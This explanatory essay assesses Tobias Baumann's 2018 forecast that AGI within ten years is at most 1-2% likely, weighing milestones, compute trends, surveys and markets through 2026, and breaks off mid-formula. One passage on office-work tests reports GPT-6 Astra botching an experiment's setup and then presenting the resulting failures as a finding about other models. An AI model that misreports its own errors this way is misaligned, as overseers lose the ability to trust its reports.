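# Tobias Baumann's 2018 Essay "Thoughts on Short Timelines"

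## What does the essay claim, and how can such a forecast be judged?

*Thoughts on short timelines* is a short essay by Tobias Baumann on how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI means AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and Baumann thought it very unlikely to arrive within ten years. He was arguing against a more worried view among some effective altruists, who look for ways to do the most good with limited time and money, and among rationalists, an overlapping community with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI. Baumann posted the essay on his site, s-risks.org, on October 23, 2018, and a copy appeared the same day on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' main discussion site. The ten years end in late 2028, so the forecast is still open.

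Forecasting is a sideline for Baumann, who describes his research as an attempt to find the best ways to reduce severe suffering, taking all sentient beings into account. In 2020 he and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, which, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering* page, concentrates on suffering risks, or s-risks. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond what has existed on Earth. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) now refers instead to "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to expected future suffering rather than to past suffering on Earth. His example is a computer simulation so complex that the individuals inside it can feel. The essay on timelines does not discuss s-risks.

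### The hypothesis and the answer

Baumann argues against the hypothesis that AGI is "10% likely to be built in the next 10 years". He ends by putting the probability at "not more than 1-2%" and inviting readers to tell him what he has missed. Both estimates imply that AGI probably won't be built by 2028, so the dispute is over how small the chance is. Three months earlier, in *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?*, Baumann had written that some kind of transition to advanced AI would come eventually, probably gradually, over decades or centuries "in subjective time".

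The difference between the two numbers can still change what people work on. In *Technical Distance to AGI*, Jeff Kaufman tried to summarize a round of conversations about AI risk using almost the same two numbers. He wrote that if current systems had a 10% chance of leading to AGI within ten years, the practical safety questions researchers were asking about them would be very important. If the chance were under 1%, the questions would be interesting and useful, but altruists would have no special reason to work on them. Baumann's 1-2% is just above Kaufman's lower threshold, so it is unclear how Kaufman's rule applies.

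Baumann supports his estimate with four arguments. First, if AGI were close, milestones on the way to it should be arriving all the time, and he saw nothing comparable since AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Second, he doesn't think progress will suddenly speed up, because AI would already have to be highly intelligent to vastly accelerate AI research, because well-funded technologies usually improve steadily, and because more excitement would not multiply the pace many times over. Third, he argues that people who give AGI a 10% chance simply because the future is so hard to predict would have to say the same of advanced nanotechnology, nuclear catastrophe, financial collapse and many other events, until they were nearly certain that something extraordinary would happen within the decade. Fourth, he finds that expert opinion is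 hard to read and that investors in financial markets, who lose money when they are wrong, dismiss short timelines.

### Two definitions of AGI

The essay uses the common definition of AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Baumann adds in brackets that he prefers an economic definition, under which AGI has arrived once autonomous machines contribute at least half of the global economy. He also says that the choice does not matter much for his purposes. He explains his preference in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, a March 2018 post about "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more powerful AI.

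Discussions of takeoff usually consider the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at every intellectual task. Baumann thought human-level AI was a poor starting point because machines and people have different strengths. In 2018 programs were already superhuman at chess and Go but still lacked common sense. Suppose an AI system is well above human level at eight kinds of task and well below it at two. It does not count as AGI until it reaches human level at those two, and by then it has had time to improve further at the other eight. By the time AI matches people at everything, it will have long surpassed them at most things. Human-level AI therefore, in Baumann's words, "marks the end of the transition to powerful AI rather than its beginning". He allowed that this would not follow if human and machine abilities converged much more than they have so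 far.

Measuring AI's share of the economy avoids having to decide when a machine became "human-level". Baumann proposed timing the rise from 10% to 90% of global economic activity. Comparing the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90% would show whether the change was accelerating. The 50% mark could then define AGI, though he conceded that this usage is nonstandard. The measure works for a single powerful system and also for many systems that spread slowly.

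Baumann's economic threshold for AGI leaves some questions open, most of which he raises in footnotes. Only systems that make decisions autonomously in some relevant sense should count, not ordinary software, and their contribution may be hard to separate from everyone else's. Much of AI's share might also come from new work that people could never do profitably. If people chose not to deploy capable AI, he would count the share it could take over if deployed. A reader commenting on the post raised a harder objection, that machines could perhaps replace 90% of what people do in today's economy, including driving and factory work, without anything resembling human-level general intelligence. If so, the world could pass Baumann's threshold well before it had AGI in the ordinary sense.

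Baumann's view that the definition hardly matters was a fair simplification in 2018, when AI was far from both human level on tasks and half of the world economy. The definition matters more for judging the forecast in late 2026, because AI is now much closer to the first threshold than to the second. The choice of definition can also change the forecast itself. Matthew, a commenter on *Thoughts on short timelines*, at first gave at least a 20% chance that a system would perform at roughly human level across nearly all precisely specified cognitive domains within ten years. Seven months later, Matthew preferred the economic definition, because AI might pass a wide range of narrow benchmarks and still be unable to automate labor, and thought AI was probably at least 30 years away. Matthew's comment lists the new framing as a primary reason for the change, among others.

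The remark also fits poorly with Baumann's own framework. If the transition ends when AI matches humans at everything, then he is rejecting the hypothesis that the whole transition will be over by late 2028. Someone can worry about the next ten years without believing that. Before reaching that point, AI would already be far better than people at many things, perhaps including parts of AI research. Yet Baumann sets aside recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, on the grounds that it affects what happens after AGI rather than how AGI is reached.

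The framework also distinguishes clock time from economic time. The world economy doubles about every 20 years, so a year of economic time means growth of about 3.5%, however many months that takes. Baumann found it plausible that a takeoff would be quick in clock time but much slower in economic time. The essay's ten years are calendar years.

### Where the 10% came from

Baumann does not name his opponents in the text but cites them through three numbered links, two of which can be identified. One is *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, a post from around the start of 2018 in which a blogger called Raemon reports the opinions of Andrew Critch, founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, together with Raemon's own. Over two years, Raemon had gone from guessing that AGI was 25 to 100 years away to thinking ten years plausible, twenty quite possible and thirty quite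 likely. Raemon writes that smart acquaintances agreed on "a reasonable chance of AGI in ten years" but not on whether that made it likely or only possible. Raemon gave no percentages, and admitted that a "somewhat embarrassing chunk" of the estimate came from what respected people seemed to think, and that those people might be taking their views from one another.

The other is almost certainly by Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016) did give a percentage in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but a reader of the EA Forum copy pointed out that it was at least 10% within twenty years, not ten years. Open Philanthropy later restated the forecast with its end date, 2036.

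Karnofsky's target was also looser. He was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted the term to include systems that lack many human abilities but, for example, greatly accelerate science. One way to qualify is close to Baumann's economic definition: AI that could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labor, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Baumann's definition, however, measures what AI actually contributes rather than what it could do. Karnofsky thought AGI would very probably count as transformative, but he did not expect all transformative AI to be AGI. His 10% is therefore not an estimate of the probability of AGI, even over twenty years.

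So neither of these writers said 10% in ten years. The figure seems to be Baumann's own way of putting a number on "non-negligible". He had introduced it with the words "say, 10%" in *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?*, where the hypothesis concerned superintelligent AGI. But he did not invent the position. One commenter on the essay linked to a collection of evidence for exactly 10% in ten years, and Matthew's first estimate was twice that.

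Comparing a twenty-year forecast with a ten-year one requires an assumption about how the probability is spread over the years. The simplest is that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. A 10% chance of AGI within twenty years then implies about a 5% chance within ten, since the chance of no AGI in ten years is the square root of 0.90, or 0.949. Baumann's 1% and 2% over ten years become 1 − 0.99² and 1 − 0.98² over twenty, or about 2% and 4%.

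| Forecast | Over ten years | Over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis Baumann attacks | 10% | 19% |
| Karnofsky's minimum, for transformative AI | about 5% | 10% |
| Baumann's upper limit, for AGI | 1-2% | about 2-4% |

The disagreement with the published forecast is therefore a factor of about 2.5 to 5, rather than the 5 to 10 the essay suggests. That is still a real difference, and Karnofsky gave only a minimum, so his best guess may have been higher. However, assuming a constant yearly chance probably overstates the probability in the early years. If the yearly chance climbed steadily from zero in May 2016, when Karnofsky wrote, the probability for the ten years from Baumann's essay to late 2028 would be about 4%, which would narrow the gap further. Karnofsky also made a more modest claim that the essay leaves out: he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would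 put the twenty-year probability at 1% or more. Baumann's figure is compatible with that claim.

### Scoring a low forecast

One event can favor one forecaster over another, but it cannot show that a probability was correct. The natural measure is the ratio of the probabilities the forecasters gave to what happened. For example, the middle of Baumann's range, 1.5%, can be compared with a forecast of 10%. If AGI arrives by late 2028, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.015, or about 6.7 to 1 in favor of the 10% forecaster. If it does not, the ratio is 0.985 / 0.90, or about 1.09 to 1 in favor of Baumann. An observer who began with no preference between them would be 87% confident in the 10% forecaster if AGI arrived by then, but only 52% confident in Baumann if it did not.

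Both forecasters thought AGI was unlikely to arrive, so its failure to arrive is only weak evidence about which of them judged better. It would take about 21 independent forecasts of the same kind, all ending without AGI, to favor the 1.5% forecaster as strongly as one arrival would favor the 10% forecaster. If the 5% derived from Karnofsky's minimum replaces the 10%, the evidence is weaker still. AGI's arrival would then favor the 5% forecaster by about 3.4 to 1, and its absence would favor the 1.5% forecaster by about 1.04 to 1. The calculation also assumes that people can agree on whether AGI has arrived. If AI did every intellectual task but contributed only a tenth of the economy, the result would count heavily against Baumann on his working definition and very slightly for him on the one he preferred.

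If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2028, that will therefore be only weak evidence that the essay was right. Baumann's reasons offer a better test than his number, because they concern things anyone can observe along the way, such as whether milestones keep coming and whether more money and talent speed up the field. Such evidence multiplies a forecaster's odds. A forecaster who starts at 1.5%, or about 66 to 1 against, would need evidence about 66 times as likely if AGI arrives by late 2028 as if it does not to reach even odds. One who starts at 10% would need evidence only nine times as likely. If both see the same few years of progress and agree that it is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by then, the first should move to about 13% and the second to about 53%. Their forecasts would then be further apart in percentage points than at the start, even though they agree about the evidence,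 so any judgment of the essay depends heavily on whether the evidence available in 2018 justified starting as low as Baumann did.

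## Was AI progressing too slowly, and was a speed-up unlikely?

Baumann's main reason for starting with such a low probability is that he saw too few milestones after AlphaGo for AGI to be close. In *Thoughts on short timelines* he counts only serious steps toward general intelligence, not ordinary machine-learning papers. His example is a program that plays many board or video games well after training on only one. He doesn't think even AlphaGo was that exceptional. AGI could still arrive within ten years if progress sped up, so he also argues that a large speed-up is unlikely.

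### How much the lack of breakthroughs proved

A gap without breakthroughs is evidence against short timelines only if it would be surprising on a short timeline. Suppose breakthroughs come at random, once a year on average if AGI is less than ten years away and once every five years if it isn't. The chance of none in the 2.6 years between AlphaGo's match and the essay is then about 7% in the first case and 59% in the second, a ratio of eight to one against short timelines. Someone who initially gave short timelines a 10% chance should lower that to about 1.4%, which is within Baumann's range. On these assumptions, the lack of breakthroughs is almost enough by itself to support his conclusion.

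However, the result depends heavily on the number of breakthroughs. If one occurred in those 2.6 years, the ratio falls to 1.6 to one, and the same person's estimate should drop only to 6.5%. If two occurred, the evidence favors short timelines and the estimate rises to about 26%.

At least one recent development was a good candidate for the sort of progress Baumann was asking for. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's leading language models. In June 2018 OpenAI trained a transformer, GPT-1, to predict text and then adapted it to a range of language tasks. Google's BERT, which took a similar approach, came out twelve days before Baumann's essay. Both models transferred what they learned from one kind of task to others, though within language rather than across games.

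Few people saw these results as steps toward AGI in 2018. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 analysis of the computing power used to train AI systems, listed the transformer paper in an appendix of interesting results that had used little computing power. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, used roughly 20,000 times as much as the transformer. Baumann's test is sound in principle, but it requires people to recognize a breakthrough soon after it happens, and most people did not recognize these.

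### Hanson's estimate

Baumann also cites a simple extrapolation by the economist Robin Hanson in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012). Hanson guessed that over twenty years his former area of AI, which deals with probability, had covered 5-10% of the distance to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the rest would take 180 to 380 years. Hanson gave a looser estimate of at least a century and maybe a great many centuries.

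He then asked other researchers the same question. He asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because choosing fields in hindsight could favor the areas that happened to do well. The answers varied a lot. Wendy Hall said computer-assisted training had come less than 1% of the way, Claire Cardie gave 20% for natural language processing, and Boi Faltings said programs for solving constraint problems had passed human level long before. Some researchers reported acceleration. Henry Kautz, for example, said in 2016 that language research had sped up noticeably in the previous five years.

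That matters because the extrapolation assumes a constant pace. A field that has covered 10% of the distance in twenty years needs another 180 years if its pace is constant, but about 16 if its pace has been doubling every five years and continues to do so.

AI Impacts, which researches how AI might develop, later applied Hanson's method to a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, 67% of whom said progress in their subfield was accelerating. The medians below come from AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*. The last column divides the time remaining in late 2018 by ten to show how much AI progress would have had to speed up, relative to its past average, to reach human level within Baumann's window.

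| Respondents | Years to human level, from 2020 | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal survey | 372 | about 37 times |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field (8 people) | 142 | about 14 times |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 | about 4 times |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field (69 people) | 24 | about 2.5 times |

Veterans may have a better sense of how hard the problems are, or newcomers may have joined when most of the progress was happening. Either way, Baumann's next argument depends largely on which survey is used. He says that more interest in AI is unlikely to raise the pace "by orders of magnitude". AGI by 2028 would require a speed-up of more than tenfold if Hanson's figure is right, but only fourfold if the larger survey is right.

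### The case against a speed-up

Baumann doubts that AI could vastly accelerate its own development in time to matter, because AGI would be close or already here by the time AI was intelligent enough to do so. He gives car speeds and computing power as examples of well-funded technologies that improved steadily. He adds that a sudden jump is even less likely if intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, since it would require progress in many of them at once. He also doesn't expect growing interest to help much, because money can't scale up the field if talented researchers are the main bottleneck, and some observers thought an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, was coming.

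To support the claim about steady improvement, Baumann cites AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which was unfinished when he wrote. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years earlier it came than the past trend would suggest. For example, if a metric has been gaining two units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly breaks from a well-established trend.

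In the final results, reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), AI Impacts found ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities across 38 trends, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The average rate of such discontinuities was about 0.1% per trend per year, or 1% per decade, which is close to Baumann's number for AGI. The true rate for an ordinary technology is probably lower, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately estimated that roughly 4 in 50 technologies had a large, robust jump at some point in their history, and suggested that even this might be too high. The two AI trends in Grace (2020), chess ratings and image recognition, were both smooth.

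So Baumann was right that large jumps are rare, but AGI could arrive early without one if a smooth trend became much steeper. Grace counted relatively sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. One of these trends is land speed records, which are very close to car speeds, Baumann's own example of steady improvement. According to AI Impacts, the records show no discontinuity of more than ten years against a single linear trend, yet their growth rate rose about 90-fold around the first jet-propelled cars, from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year.

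Some of the jumps also came from steady progress crossing a threshold. Airplanes got faster and flew farther year by year, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By the time they could, in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Someone could have seen this jump coming by tracking airplanes, but not by tracking only the Atlantic record.

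### Did intelligence scale with computing power?

The first commenter on the essay thought Baumann had missed a trend of this kind. Since about 2012, the computing power used to train the largest AI systems had been growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.5 months. The figures came from OpenAI, which later revised the doubling time to 3.4 months and found that computing power had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. Baumann had mentioned computing power only as an example of smooth progress, and its growth was smooth, but it had sped up six years before he wrote the essay.

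OpenAI expected the trend to last several more years if the economic incentives were strong enough. The largest training runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. OpenAI also found that past AI winters had little effect on the computing power used in training, which weakens Baumann's last argument.

Two other commenters, Matthew and Brian, disagreed about whether more computing power makes AI more intelligent, which it must do to bring AGI closer. Matthew argued that intelligence is competence at many different tasks plus the ability to coordinate them, and that it needs few special insights because evolution built it up gradually. He said computing power had helped with every task researchers tried, while most of the key ideas were decades old. He expected larger networks, better chips and more funding to let AI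 pass one human benchmark after another. He also expected progress to nearly halt if hardware stopped getting cheaper, parallel training stopped improving and funding stayed flat.

Brian agreed that a system able to coordinate specialized skills well would be generally intelligent, but thought that coordination was plausibly the hardest part. AI might pass every narrow test Matthew listed, such as high-school mathematics, without settling the question. Brian also doubted that anything had changed recently, since many performance trends had been fairly linear for decades. Matthew saw GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as a jump in ability, while Brian expected it to fit a reasonably continuous curve. Asked for a task AI would not manage soon, Brian named the whole job of a corporate executive. Brian said that an AI able to learn an Atari game in about as many tries as a person would be extremely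 impressive, and evidence for shorter timelines.

Seven months later Matthew had moved to much longer timelines, partly after reading Hanson and partly because of Baumann's test. Matthew now thought that if timelines were short, DeepMind and OpenAI would be making ground-breaking discoveries and the situation would be obvious. Matthew had also learned that many AI benchmarks showed continuous progress, and blamed the earlier estimate on giving too much weight to impressive recent results. But Matthew still gave an argument for short timelines in the same comment. By a rough calculation, a project with several billion dollars could train a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), about as many as the brain has synapses. The comment probably dates from early 2020, so Baumann's test had helped persuade Matthew to put less weight on scaling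 a few months before OpenAI released GPT-3, which showed how much a language model could gain from size alone.

### What happened after 2018

AI developers got the money to keep scaling. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in total. That is slower than the tenfold a year the commenter cited, but it has lasted much longer than the few years OpenAI was willing to predict. Training costs grew 3.5-fold a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give roughly the fivefold growth, so most of it came from spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar pattern, with the performance of leading machines doubling every nine months and their hardware cost doubling every year. There was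 no AI winter, and if talent was a bottleneck, it did not stop the spending from producing progress. We can't tell what would have happened without the money, since the conditions under which Matthew expected progress to halt never arose.

Progress on broad measures of ability was fairly smooth, as Baumann expected, but it became faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. The change looks like a smaller version of the one in the land speed records, where the rate of progress rose without a large jump. How dramatic the change looks depends on the scale, since steady gains on one measure can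 be exponential on another.

Robot control sped up more abruptly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems by their odds of beating a reference system. The best system's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and then more than ninefold in three months. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. This weakens Baumann's point about separate skills, because one kind of model has advanced in language, mathematics and robotics together.

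Ground-breaking results are also easier to find than they were in 2018. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Under Baumann's test, such results would now count as evidence that AGI is near.

Baumann's own example of a breakthrough has partly come true. The closest match is *Lumine* (2025), in which ByteDance researchers trained an agent on the video game Genshin Impact and found that it could complete hours-long missions in two other games without further training. But those games are similar in style, and the agent started from a model already trained on large amounts of text and images. General models have gone further. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models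 went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can explore and solve unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That comes close to what Brian said would be extremely impressive. None of these general models trained on a single game, but Baumann surely cared about learning new games quickly.

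Baumann's argument about self-improvement has held up fairly well so far. Epoch AI attributes AI progress mainly to training with more computing power, electricity and data. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that AI models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out. However, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. An intern's help falls well short of the vast acceleration that Baumann thought implausible. But his argument allows AI to speed up research once it is highly intelligent, which may happen before it can do everything people can, so a speed-up could still matter before 2028.

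### Is AI at human level yet?

Tests on ordinary office work suggest that AGI has not arrived, although Latent Space reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman says it has. Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks from their own organization, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results as they would judge an employee's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and people would have had to reject or revise the work on every task. The models did better when a task was clearly defined than when it called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that these newer models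 did not meet the standard either.

By the common definition, AI is not yet AGI, and Brian's doubts about coordination look stronger than the lists of benchmarks suggest. But the remaining distance is hard to judge, because automation has a threshold too. A model that meets 65% of the requirements saves some work but replaces nobody. Hong and colleagues had to drop a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. As with the airplanes, steady improvement could move many tasks past the threshold within a short time.

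The Remote Labor Index comes closer to Baumann's economic definition. It measures the share of 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, on which human evaluators rate an AI's work at least as good as a professional's (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the best result at 15.8%, by Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% when the index came out. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, caution that even high scores on such tests would not mean AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

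These projects also cover only part of the economy. Software is probably further along, but much other work is physical, and Playground finds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Baumann would also count work that AI could do but that people choose not to give it. Even with that work included, the total is probably far below half of the global economy. To reach half by late 2028, AI would have to take over a large part of factory work, transport and care, as well as office work, within two years.

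## Do ignorance, expert opinion or markets justify a higher probability?

Estimates of how much AI progress would have to speed up to reach human level by 2028 ranged from about 2.5 to 37 times. Such a wide range may seem to support an argument from ignorance, which Baumann says is one of the most common reasons people give for a 10% chance of AGI within ten years. The argument is that we know so little about the future that we shouldn't be confident either way, and should spread our probability widely over possible dates.

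Baumann doubts that we are so ignorant. He argues that nobody can predict which hashtags will be popular on Twitter in May 2038 because that is one specific result of a very complex process. AGI would come out of a broad trend, and we have evidence about that trend from how fast AI has been progressing, how other technologies developed, and how hard general intelligence seems to be. He is right that this evidence counts, but it would justify a very low probability only if it pointed clearly to slow progress, and much of it didn't. Baumann himself mentions that general intelligence might be a collection of many tricks or depend on a single insight, and those possibilities suggest very different timelines.

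### What 10% for everything adds up to

Baumann also objects that the same reasoning would assign a 10% probability to advanced nanotechnology, nuclear catastrophe, financial collapse and many other events. Some upheaval within ten years would then be nearly certain, which he thinks history contradicts. He doesn't calculate this probability. If *n* independent events each have probability *p*, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

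| Number of events | At 10% each | At 1.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 6% |
| 10 | 65% | 14% |
| 22 | 90% | 28% |

Baumann's four examples give only 34%, which is not obviously absurd. The argument works only if the list is longer and the events are independent. AGI might quickly produce advanced nanotechnology, for example, so the two could easily arrive together. Such clustering lowers the chance that a given decade contains any of the events, but it doesn't change the average number per decade. Someone who gives 10% to each of 22 events should still expect about two per decade in the long run.

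One reply on the EA Forum objected to Baumann's list. The commenter argued that we have plenty of relevant data on nuclear war and financial collapse, and little reason to expect new risks there, so neither needs an ignorance prior (a probability assigned before looking at specific evidence). The commenter accepted 10% for advanced nanotechnology. With only AGI and nanotechnology left, the total is 19%, which is no longer absurd. Baumann could add other technologies without a track record, but he would need about twenty more to reach 90% again.

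The reply still doesn't explain why ignorance should mean 10% and not 1%. Tom Davidson (2021) tried to work out a number for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*. In the simplest version of his method, each year of AI research since 1956 is a trial that could have produced AGI and didn't. If *p* is the chance a reasonable person would have given the first year, then after *n* failures the chance of success in the next *m* years is *m* / (1/*p* − 1 + *n* + *m*). Davidson thought *p* should be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as a central value. For the ten years from 2018, after 62 failures, this gives:

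- 0.9% if *p* is 1 in 1,000
- 2.7% if *p* is 1 in 300
- 5.8% if *p* is 1 in 100

For the probability to exceed 10%, *p* has to be more than about 1 in 29, so the first AI researchers would have needed a better than 3% chance of building AGI in their first year. Davidson's final estimate was about 8% by 2036, higher than the simple version suggests, partly because he also counted growth in research effort and computing power as extra trials. So Baumann was right that ignorance alone doesn't justify 10%, but it doesn't easily justify a figure as low as 1% either.

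### Ord's broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord made a better case for wide distributions in March 2026. He argues that well-informed people have disagreed about timelines for years, so anyone who insists on a narrow range of dates has to assume that equally capable people are mistaken. Ord adds that forecasters' own ranges are much wider than their headline dates suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* who is known for short timelines, had an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord concludes that most people should have "broad timelines" rather than short or long ones. He forecasts when AI will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and will be able to take over the world if misaligned. His median is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred.

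Baumann's arithmetic doesn't apply to this argument, because Ord's probabilities come from people who have studied AI, not from a rule about poorly understood events. But even a very broad distribution doesn't have to give the next ten years 10%. Someone in 2018 who thought AGI equally likely in each of the next 200 years would give the first ten years 5%. If they instead thought each doubling of the waiting time equally likely, from 5 years up to 500, they would give the first ten years 15%.

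Ord's reasoning applies more directly to 2018 as a rule about disagreement. If Baumann had given equal weight to his own 1.5% and an equally well-informed opponent's 10%, he would have arrived at almost 6%. To keep his estimate at 1.5%, he would have had to believe that his opponents were less reliable than he was, and the essay does give reasons to think so.

### Whose opinion counts?

Baumann found the opinions of machine-learning researchers hard to interpret. In some surveys they gave human-level AI a non-negligible chance of arriving within ten years, but his impression from meeting them was that most of them dismissed the idea confidently and didn't engage with it seriously. A commenter on the essay couldn't confirm that impression, and cited a talk in which OpenAI's Greg Brockman argued that near-term AGI could not be ruled out.

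*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Katja Grace and colleagues (2017) reported the best survey at the time, the 2016 survey that AI Impacts used to estimate progress. The researchers asked everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 352 people, or 21%, replied. Their combined forecast gave this a 10% chance within nine years, by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years. This timeline is at least as short as the one Baumann rejected.

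However, Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their 50% date was 122 years away rather than 45, and their 10% date twenty years away rather than nine. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so the dates should be close together. The EA Forum commenter who wanted an ignorance prior for AGI took the gap of more than 75 years as a sign of unusual uncertainty. The inconsistency is also a reason not to rely on the nine-year figure. As with Karnofsky's forecast, a 10% chance within twenty years means only about 5% within ten. The survey contradicts Baumann's impression that researchers dismissed short timelines, but it doesn't show that they had a settled view.

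Forecasts still depended on the question's wording in a larger survey by Grace and colleagues in 2023. The 2,778 researchers who replied gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. For machines doing every occupation, the date was 2116.

Baumann also considered that smart people in effective altruism tended to take short timelines seriously. He objected that this group is self-selected, because people who think AGI is coming soon are much more likely to spend years thinking about it. He added that no one outside the community had confirmed their expertise. One commenter suggested looking only at people who had joined the movement for another cause and later thought hard about AI, and reported that their timelines were roughly the same. Another replied that some selection remains, since someone might spend twenty hours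 on the question, decide AI isn't important and move on without writing anything down. But the same commenter noted that people who expect AGI in 20, 30 or 50 years also keep working on it, so the group still included some people who doubted AGI would arrive within ten years.

Later forecasts show how hard it is to tell whether people expect AGI soon because they know more about AI or because they were selected for an interest in it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030. Its timelines were much shorter than those of other successful forecasters, but its members had engaged more with AI and were selected for interest in it, so either explanation could be right. Selection for an interest in AI can't explain the results of a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, though, where general-purpose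 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on other subjects) now expect AGI slightly sooner than the AI experts do.

### Would more people believe it if it were true?

Baumann compared the number of people who believe in short timelines with the number he would expect if short timelines were true and if they were false. The existence of some clever believers isn't enough, because some people will believe in short timelines even if they are false, as happened in earlier periods of AI hype. Likewise, a few stubborn professors will reject short timelines even if they are true. Baumann thought there were fewer believers than he would expect if short timelines were true, and perhaps somewhat more than he would expect if they were false, though he was less sure of the second comparison.

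This is a sensible way to use opinion as evidence, but two things weaken it. The believers may not have formed their views independently, as Raemon admitted. And Baumann expected that if short timelines were true, only stubborn professors would remain unconvinced, which describes the last stage. AGI could be ten years away without most experts realizing it yet, particularly if the results that were evidence of this looked unremarkable when they came out. In that case, we would expect few believers in 2018 whether or not timelines were short.

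### What markets can tell us

Baumann puts more trust in investors, whose implicit opinion, he writes, is "to confidently dismiss the possibility of short timelines". To use made-up numbers, if a technology company has a 10% chance of becoming 20 times as valuable because of AGI, it should already trade at 2.9 times its ordinary value.

Commenters on the essay disagreed about what to infer from market prices. One argued that market predictions three to five years ahead are mostly garbage and get worse after that, and that technology companies' high valuations suggested investors did expect something important. Another replied that Google traded at 19 times expected earnings and Facebook at 16, compared with 15 for the S&P 500, but agreed that stock analysts realistically look no more than three years ahead. Even if Google's whole premium over the S&P 500 came from a 10% chance of AGI, investors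 would have expected AGI to make the company less than four times as valuable. A third commenter doubted that markets are good at pricing events that happen less than once a century.

Share prices have another problem: AGI might enrich a company nobody can invest in yet, or kill the shareholders. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish avoided it in 2023 by looking at real interest rates, the return on lending after inflation. In the standard economic model,

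*r* = *ρ* + *θg*,

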